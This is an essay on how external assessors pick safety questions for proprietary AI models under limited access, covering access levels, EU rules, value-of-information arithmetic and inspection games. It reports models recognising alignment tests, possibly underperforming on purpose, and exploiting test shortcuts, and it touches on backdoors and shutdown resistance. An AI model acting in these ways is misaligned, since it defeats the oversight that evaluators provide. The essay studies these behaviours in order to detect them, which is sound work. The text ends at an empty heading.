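# Choosing which safety questions to ask about a proprietary AI system when access is limited

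## What outside assessors can see, and what limits them

An outside assessment of an AI system is done by people who do not work for its developer, the company that built it. They may be academics or journalists, or work for a specialist testing firm or a government institute. The developer controls what they may see and for how long, and before a release they often get only a few days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and Apollo Research, a firm that looks for signs that models covertly pursue goals of their own, had less than a week to evaluate it.

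An assessor with a week of access has more questions than they can answer in that time. They may want to know whether the model could help a novice break into a company's network, whether it would hide a failed task from the person who set it, whether the filters around it stop dangerous requests, and whether the developer has acted on the findings of its own tests.

### What the questions are about

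In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish a model's capability from its propensity, which is its tendency to act one way when it could also act another. Capability includes whether a model can break into a network, and propensity includes whether it would conceal a failure. The paper treats the testing of safeguards as a separate category. It also lists studies of human uplift, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

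The results of capability tests depend on how much effort the assessor puts in. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack simulation run by the UK institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget. A model that fails such a test might therefore pass with more tokens or tools.

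An assessor studying safeguards, such as refusal training and filters that block dangerous answers, usually wants both the public version of the model and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer everything. When the public version refuses a request, a safeguard may have worked, or the model may lack the skill to answer. The assessor can find out which by giving the same request to the helpful-only version.

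Querying a model cannot show how the company behaves, such as whether managers weighed the test results before approving the release or which employees can access the unprotected model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a joint statement of practice from an industry body of large developers, describes reviews in which outsiders trace the argument from test results to the decision to deploy. The reviewers work from documents, and the Forum concedes that these describe the design the company intended, which may differ from what it actually runs.

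### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and see outputs. This suits questions about whether a model can do a given thing. For example, the assessor can tell the model to break into a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because the possible inputs vastly outnumber any sample of them. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a bad behaviour.

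Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose an assessor wants to know how likely a model is to reply "approve" to a fraudulent invoice. With black-box access, the assessor can only estimate this by asking many times and counting, but output probabilities give the figure for that prompt in one query if the model answers without reasoning first.

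Another kind of grey-box information is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide from outsiders. It matters most for questions about propensity, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). OpenAI describes a test of its model GPT-5.5 in which Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign of deliberate underperformance. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test, versus none in the comparison runs. An assessor who saw only the answers would not have known that this recognition may have affected the result.

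White-box access lets the assessor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe techniques that work on these internals. With one of them, an assessor could test whether a model relies on a person's gender in a loan decision by erasing the model's internal representation of gender and checking whether the decision changes.

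A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in training. An assessor with several checkpoints can investigate when a behaviour appeared, such as whether the model already had a habit of flattering users before the last round of training. If the assessor has only one early checkpoint, the findings may not apply to the released model, because the developer may change it before release.

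Writers define these access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count raw chain of thought as black-box access. Hurel and colleagues borrow their three levels but classify raw chain of thought as grey-box, which seems better because outsiders often cannot see it. An assessor negotiating with a developer is better off naming the specific items they want than asking for "grey-box access".

### Three levels, and the EU's standard

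Besides the depth of model access, Charnock and colleagues consider what information the developer shares and how much time it gives assessors. The information may concern training data, deployment, internal tests or safety measures, and disclosure on each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. On internal tests, minimal disclosure can be a yes or no. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, an organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial disclosure would add methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure would add the full reports and transcripts.

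They then combine access, information and time into three levels, and match each to a phrase in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most capable models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods.

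| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries and outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only version, filters on or off | Adds output probabilities, control over sampling, further training on the assessor's own data | Adds activations and gradients (how outputs respond to small internal changes), full access to filters |
| Information | Standing instructions to the model, topics in its training data, statements about internal tests, how filters work and perform | Adds detailed test methods and run-time settings | Adds contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts |
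| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Phrase in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested for | Minor updates, or low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that hang on the result |

The matching is the authors' own interpretation, and they expect to revise it. The Code's appendix on evaluations is less specific about access than the table. It calls for "adequate" access and already lists activations and gradients among what evaluation teams should have "as appropriate", without defining when that is. It is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. By that measure, a one-week assessment does not meet even level 1, whatever else the developer supplied. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of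 no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The Code also lets developers forgo outside assessment before a release if they show that the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if they search early for qualified assessors and find none. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement, including requests for access to models, starts on 2 August 2026.

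More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Output probabilities partly make up for a lack of time, because they give more reliable estimates from fewer samples. A large set of internal documents takes time to read, so it is little use to an assessor who has only four days. Documents also can't replace deeper access to the model. An assessor who has the whole training dataset will still struggle to find a backdoor if they can only query the model. Experiments can measure how much an audit improves with deeper access.

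### What runs short

The query budget is the number of inputs or test runs that an assessor can pay for or that the developer allows. Developers limit the rate of requests to their public products, and those limits alone may keep an assessor from running enough tests to get a statistically significant result. Budgets also cover less testing than they did when a test was a single question and answer, because a model working on a long task with tools can use millions of tokens.

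Time also limits what assessors can do. Charnock and colleagues judge that assessors with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run the ones that failed, so they fall back on public benchmarks and basic prompting. More staff would help, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that few people can both draw out a model's abilities and judge the subject matter.

Assessors also need staff after the tests have run. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the initial results suggested the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate dropped to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded. An assessor with enough computing power to run the tests but no staff to review the results would have published the higher figure.

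A lack of computing power can prevent outside assessors from running a test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it for dangerous uses to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the major laboratories could have repeated this. At OpenAI's request, assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results, and the company changed the final procedure in response.

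That case also shows how scope limits what assessors can learn. The scope of an assessment is the set of questions, models, data and dates that the two sides agree it will cover. Here the scope was the developer's own experiment, so the assessors could find faults in that experiment but could not learn what a different one would have shown.

Confidentiality agreements also limit what assessors can publish. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. According to contract excerpts the company has published, confidential information includes the assessor's own work product, the terms of the contract, and the outputs of any model that is still unreleased when the assessor wants to publish. Assessors may publish for research and education, but only after OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing. The company describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and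 Apollo have both published reports after such a review. This kind of review can also lead to redaction, in which the developer removes confidential material from the published report.

The EU Code offers better terms to assessors who examine a model after its release. Its provisions on monitoring released models commit developers to give an adequate number of these assessors free access, not to retaliate against them, and to delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional need. For work before a release, much still depends on the contract. A finding that stays inside the company can change a release decision but cannot inform the public, so an assessor should decide which of these they want to do before choosing a question.

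### Why developers restrict access

Developers defend the limits on grounds of trade secrets, security, privacy and cost. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and model weights protected as intellectual property. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft of the Code that called for "non-restrictive" access to models. It argued that such access went far beyond the norm of admitting select assessors under strict security and confidentiality terms. It argued instead for outside research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) once a model was on the market. It also raised the privacy concern that monitoring a released model can reach into customers' own systems, and may conflict with the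 rules that bind heavily regulated customers.

Hurel and colleagues wrote about the security risks of outside access for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts, some of them from the developers. The dangers they list include theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, and accounts that stay open after an assessment ends. A loose precedent is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, after which the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Output probabilities also carry some risk, since they can help an outsider infer a model's size and architecture. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not all come from outside assessments. But incidents did occur in outside testers' environments in 2026,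 and OpenAI wrote afterwards that the security around models must advance as the models do.

Outside assessment takes both money and attention. Repeating a developer's tests in full requires substantial time and computing power. The developer's staff must also secure the assessors' access and answer their questions, often while they are preparing a release.

These reasons do not support every limit equally. Fear of theft is a reason to keep the weights on the developer's own servers, but it hardly explains giving assessors five days instead of twenty. The shorter period is explained by the release date, which the developer chooses. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly within reach today, because an assessor can work through an interface while the weights stay where they are. They base this judgement on published practice rather than a security test, and they accept that some tools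 for protecting secrets during deeper access are still too slow or cumbersome for wide use.

Most assessors will keep working within limits that someone else has set, unless they can work inside the company with its resources, as a few have. They can still choose which question to spend the week on, whether that is the network break-in, the concealed failure, the filters or the company's conduct, and design a test that can answer it with the runs, days and documents they have. They waste their access if they ask whether a model recognises tests but read only its final answers, or if they carefully test something that would change nobody's decision.

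## How to value a question before asking it

Before using any access on a question, an assessor can estimate how much the answer would improve a decision. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. The estimate has to refer to a particular decision, such as whether to release a model on schedule or delay it.

### From uncertainty to decisions

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication to score an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. The score depends on the prior, the probabilities that the experimenter holds beforehand. It does not account for decisions that might depend on the result, and Lindley applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

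That suits an academic who wants to understand a model, but only some uncertainties matter to an assessor who must advise on a release. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, objected to measures of information that ignore consequences in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He pointed out that if losing all your money in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, the two events carry the same information on Shannon's measure.

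Howard's alternative compares the best that a decision-maker can do with and without the answer. Howard worked in profits, but the formula is the same for losses:

Value of a question = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss of the best action after the answer

An expected loss is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second term also averages over the possible answers, since nobody knows in advance which one will come back. With actions a, states of the world s, answers e and losses L, the formula is:

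V = minₐ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s) − Σₑ P(e) minₐ Σₛ P(s | e) L(a, s)

In the first term the decision-maker picks one action and keeps it, while in the second they can pick a different action for each answer. They could always pick the same one every time, so having the choice cannot raise their expected loss. This is the core of the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a rational agent should never turn down free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea back through Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof also shows that free evidence is worth nothing when the same action is best whatever the answer.

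Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. It is unsure of its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and of the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96, and learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to decide whether it wins the contract. An assessor's questions can differ in the same way, so the most uncertain topic is not always the one to spend the week on.

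### A release decision worked through

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and releasing a safe one causes no loss. Delaying prevents the harm but causes a loss of 5 whether or not the model is dangerous. The expected loss is 10 from releasing now and 5 from delaying, so delaying is the best action without further evidence. Releasing becomes the better choice only if the chance of danger drops below 5%.

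The assessor is choosing between two questions. Test A is a behavioural test that 10% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones fail. Search B checks the company's records for signs of trouble during internal use, and finds them for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Chance of danger afterwards | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A: fail | 2.8% | 35.7% | Delay | 5 |
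| Test A: pass | 97.2% | 9.3% | Delay | 5 |
| Search B: evidence found | 17% | 47.1% | Delay | 5 |
| Search B: nothing found | 83% | 2.4% | Release | 2.4 |

Test A leads to a delay whether the model passes or fails, so the expected loss stays at 5 and the test is worth 0. Search B leads to a release 83% of the time and lowers the expected loss to about 2.85, so it is worth about 2.15.

An assessor who knew for certain which models were dangerous would delay only those, for an expected loss of 0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 4.5, and no question about whether this model is dangerous can be worth more to this decision. The assessor can reject any study that costs more than 4.5 without working out its error rates. Howard used the bound in the same way when he advised the company not to hire cost accountants unless their fee was well below 1/96.

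Lindley's measure still assigns test A a positive value, about 0.01 bits, compared with about 0.16 bits for the search. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The test shifts the assessor's beliefs slightly, but never far enough to change what they should do.

### Why an alarming topic can make a worthless question

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer favors danger over safety. It is the answer's probability if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Finding evidence in search B has a ratio of 80/10, or 8, which moves the odds to 8 to 9. Finding nothing has a ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22, which moves them to 2 to 81.

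A question is diagnostic if its likely answer depends on whether the system is dangerous or safe. This has nothing to do with how alarming the topic is. Resistance to shutdown is a serious concern, but if an assessor asks a model outright whether it would resist, a dangerous model and a safe one would both probably say no, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the assessor learns almost nothing.

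Beth Barnes, who founded METR, described a less obvious case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A model with a hidden chain of thought could recognise a dangerous-capability test (evaluation awareness) and deliberately do a mediocre job. Barnes did not think this very likely. But the test "really would give the same answer" for a weak model as for a capable one that underperforms on purpose, so anyone relying on the result is relying on their prior belief that models don't do this.

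Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies this problem for red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models. If it also succeeds against 90% of safe ones, its failure against a particular model is no evidence of whether that model is safe. If it succeeds against 85% of safe ones, five independent failures give slightly less evidence of safety than one failure of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore does not by itself make a procedure informative.

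Test A is a different case, because failing it does say something. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 5, not far below the 8 for evidence found in search B. But the assessor would delay anyway, so only a reassuring answer can change the decision. Kaur gives a formula for how strong that answer has to be. Release is justified when the likelihood ratio is at or below

τ = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

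where the loss ratio is the cost of releasing an unsafe model relative to that of an unnecessary delay. In the example, a wrong release costs 95 more than a delay would have and an unnecessary delay costs 5, so the loss ratio is 19. The prior odds are 1/9, which puts the threshold at about 0.47. Finding nothing in search B has a ratio of 0.22 and clears it easily. A pass on test A has a ratio of 0.92. The model would have to pass nine independent runs to reach the threshold, and the nine runs together would be worth only about 0.07.

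Severity can also distract AI models deciding whether to look for evidence. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) offered four models a safety report before they deployed a fictional system. They earned 100 points for a successful deployment and lost 150 if it failed, however severe the problem was. Based on the points alone, they should have given a lot of weight to the probability of a problem and none to its severity. Yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% changed how often they looked by at most 21 percentage points, while raising the severity from negligible to high increased how often OpenAI's o3 looked from 15% to 89% of the time.

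### Cost, overlap and order

Good's proof applies to free evidence, but every question uses some of an assessor's money, queries or days. If search B uses resources worth 0.5, in the same units as the losses, its net value is 1.65. When days are the scarce resource, a question has to be compared with whatever else the assessor could do in the same time. For example, a four-day question worth 2.15 is a worse choice than two two-day questions worth 1.2 each, provided the answers to those two do not overlap.

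When answers overlap, their values cannot be added together. Suppose the assessor can also search a second set of records that is as reliable as the first and has independent errors. The first search is worth 2.15 and the two together are worth about 3.27, so the second adds only 1.12. A third such search would add 0.12, so if each search costs 0.5, the assessor should stop after two. If the second set is a copy of the first, searching it adds nothing.

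Answers can also be worth more together than separately. Howard's company gains 29/96 from learning both its own cost and the rival bid, slightly more than the sum of the gains from learning each alone. The effect can be much larger in an assessment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's records are too patchy for search B to find anything, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the assessor searches without knowing whether the records are too patchy, an empty result may mean a clean history or missing files. It leaves the chance of danger at 6.6%, still too high for release, so the search alone is worth nothing.

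A quick question asked first can make the search worthwhile. The assessor asks whether the company logged internal incidents throughout the period, and checks the answer against a few dates. The answer doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, so this question too is worth 0 alone. But if the records prove complete, the search is again worth 2.15, and if they don't, the assessor can spend the time elsewhere. Asking the two questions in this order is worth about 1.07 on average, before subtracting the effort involved. If the search takes effort equal to 0.5 on the same scale, the assessor spends that effort only half the time. An assessor who scored each question separately would have dropped both. The same reasoning applies to individual queries when each answer helps the assessor choose the next input.

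The answers to two questions may be wrong for the same reason. If the developer failed to log an incident, a search of the logs and an interview with the person who keeps them will probably both miss it. Before adding a second question, the assessor should consider what could make the answer to the first one wrong and whether it would also affect the answer to the second.

### Disputed numbers

An assessor and a developer will often disagree about the chance that a new model is dangerous, since nobody can look it up, but they may still agree on which question to ask. The table keeps the example's costs and error rates and changes only the prior probability that the model is dangerous.

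| Prior chance of danger | Best action without asking | Value of test A | Value of search B | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | 0.09 | 1.03 | 1.90 |
| 5% | Either | 0.38 | 3.33 | 4.75 |
| 10% | Delay | 0 | 2.15 | 4.50 |
| 15% | Delay | 0 | 0.98 | 4.25 |
| 20% | Delay | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

A developer who puts the chance at 2% wants to release now, and an assessor who puts it at 15% wants to delay. Both should value the search at about 1, and anyone in between should value it more. They would disagree about whether the search has value only if one of them had a prior below roughly 0.7% or above roughly 19%, because then no result could change that person's decision. In a discussion of the weight of evidence, Good considered probabilities with upper and lower values more fundamental than sharp ones, and used sharp ones only for simplicity.

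The losses are even harder to estimate, but the example does not require the loss from harm to be exactly 100. If the loss from delay stays at 5, search B is useful for any loss from harm between about 11 and 207. Below that range, the assessor would release the system even if the search found evidence, and above it, they would delay even if it found none. For a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, search B could not change the decision, and only a much more discriminating question would help.

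An assessor can sometimes rank two questions without putting a value on either. *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) shows when one experiment is at least as valuable as another for every possible set of actions and losses. For yes-or-no answers about two possibilities, this holds when the range of probabilities one experiment can lead to contains the other's range. Suppose test A can move the chance of danger from 10% to 9.3% or 35.7%, and search B can move it to 2.4% or 47.1%. B's range contains A's, so if they cost the same, the assessor should choose B whatever the losses from harm or delay. When neither range contains the other, the choice depends on the losses.

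The assessor also needs evidence for the error rates. Kaur recommends running a procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, which shows how often the procedure detects it. Developers routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rates. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure, because measuring it requires a model that really is safe. An assessor who can only put an upper limit on false alarms can use that limit as a cautious estimate when judging how much a clean result is worth. For a search of company records, the rates will usually be rough judgements, and the assessor should check whether the ranking would change if they are wrong.

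An assessor who distrusts any single prior can compare each option's worst expected loss over the range of priors that people find plausible. For priors between 2% and 15%, searching first and releasing only if nothing turns up has an expected loss of at most about 4.0. Delaying immediately has a loss of 5, and releasing immediately has an expected loss of up to 15, so the assessor would search first. Some people would rather avoid probabilities and prepare for the worst case, but for such an assessor that rule is worse. Any release could lead to a loss of 100, so anyone who followed the rule literally would delay after every answer short of proof, and asking questions would serve no purpose.

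### When someone else makes the decision

The calculation assumes that whoever asks the question also decides what to do with the answer, but an outside assessor rarely makes that decision. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of the zero-value result for companies that evaluate their own AI agents. If the company cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation brings no benefit and the company loses the money it spent on it. If it can repair one of two faults, it gains from learning which is worse. These results come from a mathematical model that the paper does not test on its data.

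For an outsider, the value of a question depends on what the developer would do without the answer. If the developer plans to release unless someone shows it a bad result, the expected loss is 10 by the assessor's numbers. If it would delay after a failure on test A, the test lowers the loss to 9.14 and is worth 0.86, although it was worth nothing to an assessor who would have delayed anyway. For this developer, search B is worth 7.15. That exceeds the 4.5 for perfect information because the developer's plan was worse than delaying. Persuading it to delay would have reduced the loss by 5 without any search. If the developer has only a 50% chance of acting on what the search finds, the search's value drops to about 3.6.

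The assessor should therefore find out before the work starts what the developer would do after each possible result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations, has a field for recording which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger actions such as blocking a release, redesigning the system or monitoring it more closely. An assessor can ask the developer for the same information in writing when they agree the scope. If the developer cannot name any result that would change its plans, the assessor could choose another question or seek the right to publish, so that regulators or customers can act on the answer.

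The answer to a safety question can inform decisions other than whether to release a model. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on digital experimentation, argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making, but that many need not determine a launch. For example, a test of one debugging task may show engineers what to fix in a coding agent without giving them a reason to withhold it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes argues that evaluation may be most useful before the developer trains a larger model. By the end of training, the company has spent the money, staff want to use the model, and thieves could steal it. A public release is comparatively easy to reverse unless the weights are public. A question about existing models whose answer changes the next training plan could therefore be worth more than one whose answer delays a release by a week.

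An answer also has to stay true until someone acts on it. Zhang and Esposito tracked an AI agent that conducts job interviews and found that its measured reliability shifted even between recorded updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from this drift was as large as the biggest change they saw across an update, though the estimate is imprecise. An assessor should value an answer less if the developer keeps adjusting the model.

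### Leaving time for dangers nobody has listed

A danger that nobody has thought of is not in the table and has no prior or estimated effort, so the formula assigns no value to looking for it, however bad it may be. An assessor who follows the calculation strictly would spend the whole week on dangers already in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way a system may fail, and that some harms surface only in use.

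The remedy is to reserve a share of the time for open exploration, such as reading transcripts, trying unusual tasks, and following up whatever looks odd. Such reading exposed the shortcuts in METR's review of GPT-5.4's runs. Planned questions tend to add less as their answers overlap, and in the example the third search adds only 0.12. If that search takes one day of a five-day assessment, dropping it frees a fifth of the time for exploration, which would need to find something important only occasionally to be worth more than the search.

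The arithmetic cannot determine how much time to reserve for exploration, because it includes no estimate of what exploration will find. It makes sense to reserve more for a new kind of system than for a minor update to a familiar one, where earlier assessors have had time to find surprises. The assessor should fix the amount before the work starts, because once it is under way, any listed question will look more valuable than an unplanned search. They should also write it into the scope, or the developer may treat an unexpected line of inquiry as outside the agreement. Some of the exploration should happen early in the week, so that the assessor still has time to test whatever turns up.

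## Questioning a company that can prepare its answers

An assessor who expects a search of company records to expose 80% of dangerous models assumes that nobody has altered or removed incriminating records first. A developer that wants to release on schedule has a reason to do this, and it takes little effort if the developer knows which records the assessor will open.

Meta's Ad Library is a public tool for searching the advertisements on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they turned up in Japan. The regulators then saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying advertisements systematically.

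### Ten claims and two checks

Suppose a developer makes ten factual claims about its safety work, for example that the safety team signed off on every release, and the assessor has time to verify two. If the developer knows which two, it can make sure those are true, and the assessor cannot catch a false claim among the other eight.

If the assessor instead draws the two at random once all ten claims are in writing, the chance of catching at least one false claim is

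1 − C(N − f, k) / C(N, k)

where N is the number of claims, f the number of false ones, k the number of checks, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 45 possible pairs among ten claims. If one claim is false, 36 of the pairs miss it, so the chance of detection is 20%. If three are false, only 21 pairs miss them all, and the chance is 53%.

Two random checks are therefore fairly good at exposing a developer that misstates things often, and poor at finding a single false claim. But a 20% chance of detection may be enough to stop the developer from making the claim. A false claim does not pay if

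chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false claim

where the penalty is everything the developer loses when the assessor catches it, including the gain itself. At 20%, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain.

| False claims | Chance that two checks catch at least one | Total gain, at 1 per claim | Single penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 38% | 2 | 5.3 |
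| 3 | 53% | 3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 78% | 5 | 6.4 |

In the last column, the developer is assumed to face the same penalty however many false claims are discovered. A penalty of 5.2 would then deter one false claim but not three. Penalising each discovered false claim separately avoids this problem. Every false claim has the same 20% chance of discovery, so a penalty just above 5 for each one discovered deters them all.

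### Keeping a check in reserve

When a promise concerns the developer's day-to-day conduct, the assessor has no finished list of claims to draw from. Dresher (1962) analysed this kind of problem for RAND, an American research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. An inspector may examine a fixed number of items from an assembly line, or of seismic events under a nuclear test ban, and the other side may have tampered with what the inspector samples. Game theorists call such models inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes their purpose as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that makes the inspected party obey the rules.

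*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates and extends Dresher's game. To apply the game here, suppose a developer has promised that staff will review every alert from the system monitoring its internal AI agents, and the assessor can sit with the reviewers on one day out of five. The developer wants to skip the reviews on one day. It gains 1 if the assessor is absent that day and loses 1 if the assessor is present, and it can see whether the assessor has already visited.

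If the developer knows the date of the visit, it skips another day and gains 1. In von Stengel's solution, the assessor visits on the first day with probability 1/6. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/5 on the second day, 1/4 on the third and 1/3 on the fourth, and the assessor comes on the last day for certain. This reduces the developer's expected gain to 2/3. In general, with n days, m visits and a loss of b when the assessor catches the developer, the expected gain is

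C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ C(n, i) bᵐ⁻ⁱ

A second visit reduces it to 3/8 and a third to 2/13.

Overall, the schedule makes a visit on the last day twice as likely as on any other day. Once the assessor has used the only visit, the developer can skip reviews without risk, so the visit deters most before it is used. If the developer loses 5 instead of 1 when caught, the assessor should save the visit for the last day 60% of the time, and the developer's expected gain falls to 0.4. The assessor usually cannot know whether the developer has already skipped a day, but the schedule is the same either way.

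The assessor can announce these probabilities without revealing the day. Von Stengel also analyses games in which a discovered violation hurts both sides. In these games, an inspector does better by publicly committing to the random schedule, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains.

### Which answers to check

Developers have more reason to invent some answers than others. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two parties, the first of whom has an income that the second can verify only at a cost. Before either knows the income, they agree how much the first will pay the second and when the second will verify the income. The payment must be the same for all unverified incomes, since the first party would otherwise report whichever of them required the smallest payment. Under Townsend's assumptions,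 the best fixed rule is a flat payment when income is high and verification when it is low. Ordinary debt works this way, because a firm is audited only if it says it can't repay its bond in full.

A developer that reports that its model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold may have to add safeguards or delay the release. It avoids both if it reports that the model stayed below the threshold. The assessor should therefore focus its checks on reports that a model stayed below the threshold, much as an auditor would check claims of low income.

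Townsend then shows that checking such reports only some of the time can be better for both parties. Suppose a firm owes 60 if it earns 100 and 20 if it earns 40. If it earns 100 and reports this truthfully, it keeps 40. If it instead reports 40, it keeps 80 when nobody checks and, under a harsh contract, nothing when somebody does. Checking half of the low reports is enough to remove the advantage of lying, and costs half as much as checking them all. A firm that dislikes risk would need fewer checks. Townsend notes that government bank audits and, reportedly, tax audits are partly random.

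The model assumes that verification always reveals the truth and that both sides keep to the contract. An assessor reading company documents can't rely on either assumption.

### When lying carries no penalty

Checks can improve an assessor's judgement even when the assessor cannot impose any penalty, for example because its contract lets the developer block publication. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts, and the listener can check only one. The speaker says whatever is most likely to persuade the listener and faces no penalty for lying. The listener decides which fact to check, unlike Townsend's uninformed party, who decides whether to check.

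No rule removes all errors. Suppose a request is justified only if two facts are both good, and the listener can check only one. A speaker with one bad fact can make the same claims as an honest speaker with none. If the listener checks the first fact, speakers whose second fact is bad are wrongly accepted, and vice versa. If the listener refuses everyone, the honest speaker is wrongly refused. Under any rule, the error probabilities for these three kinds of speaker add up to at least 1. However, the best rule never has an overall error rate above one third, because the listener can refuse every request when fewer than a third are justified and otherwise check one fact at random.

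Whether the check should be random depends on the claim. Suppose a developer says that it changed its filter after an incident, and the assessor can inspect only the old version or the new one, not both. Neither version alone shows whether anything changed. If there are ten possible versions, all equally likely at both dates, an assessor who always believes the claim is wrong 10% of the time. By Glazer and Rubinstein's results, an assessor using the best fixed rule is wrong 9% of the time. An assessor who asks the developer to name both versions and then inspects one at random is wrong only 5% of the time.

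For other claims, a random check is worse. Take two test scores that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where the model deserves to pass if they add up to at least 1. Checking a random score leads to the wrong decision 25% of the time. If the assessor lets the developer choose which score to prove, and accepts only a score of at least 2/3, the error rate drops to 17%, which no rule can beat. But this result depends on there being only two scores. Suppose a system needs at least two of three safeguards to work, and each is as likely to work as not. The best rule without randomness is wrong 25% of the time. Having the developer name two safeguards it claims work, then testing one of them at random, lowers the error rate to 19%.

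### Preparing the model's answers

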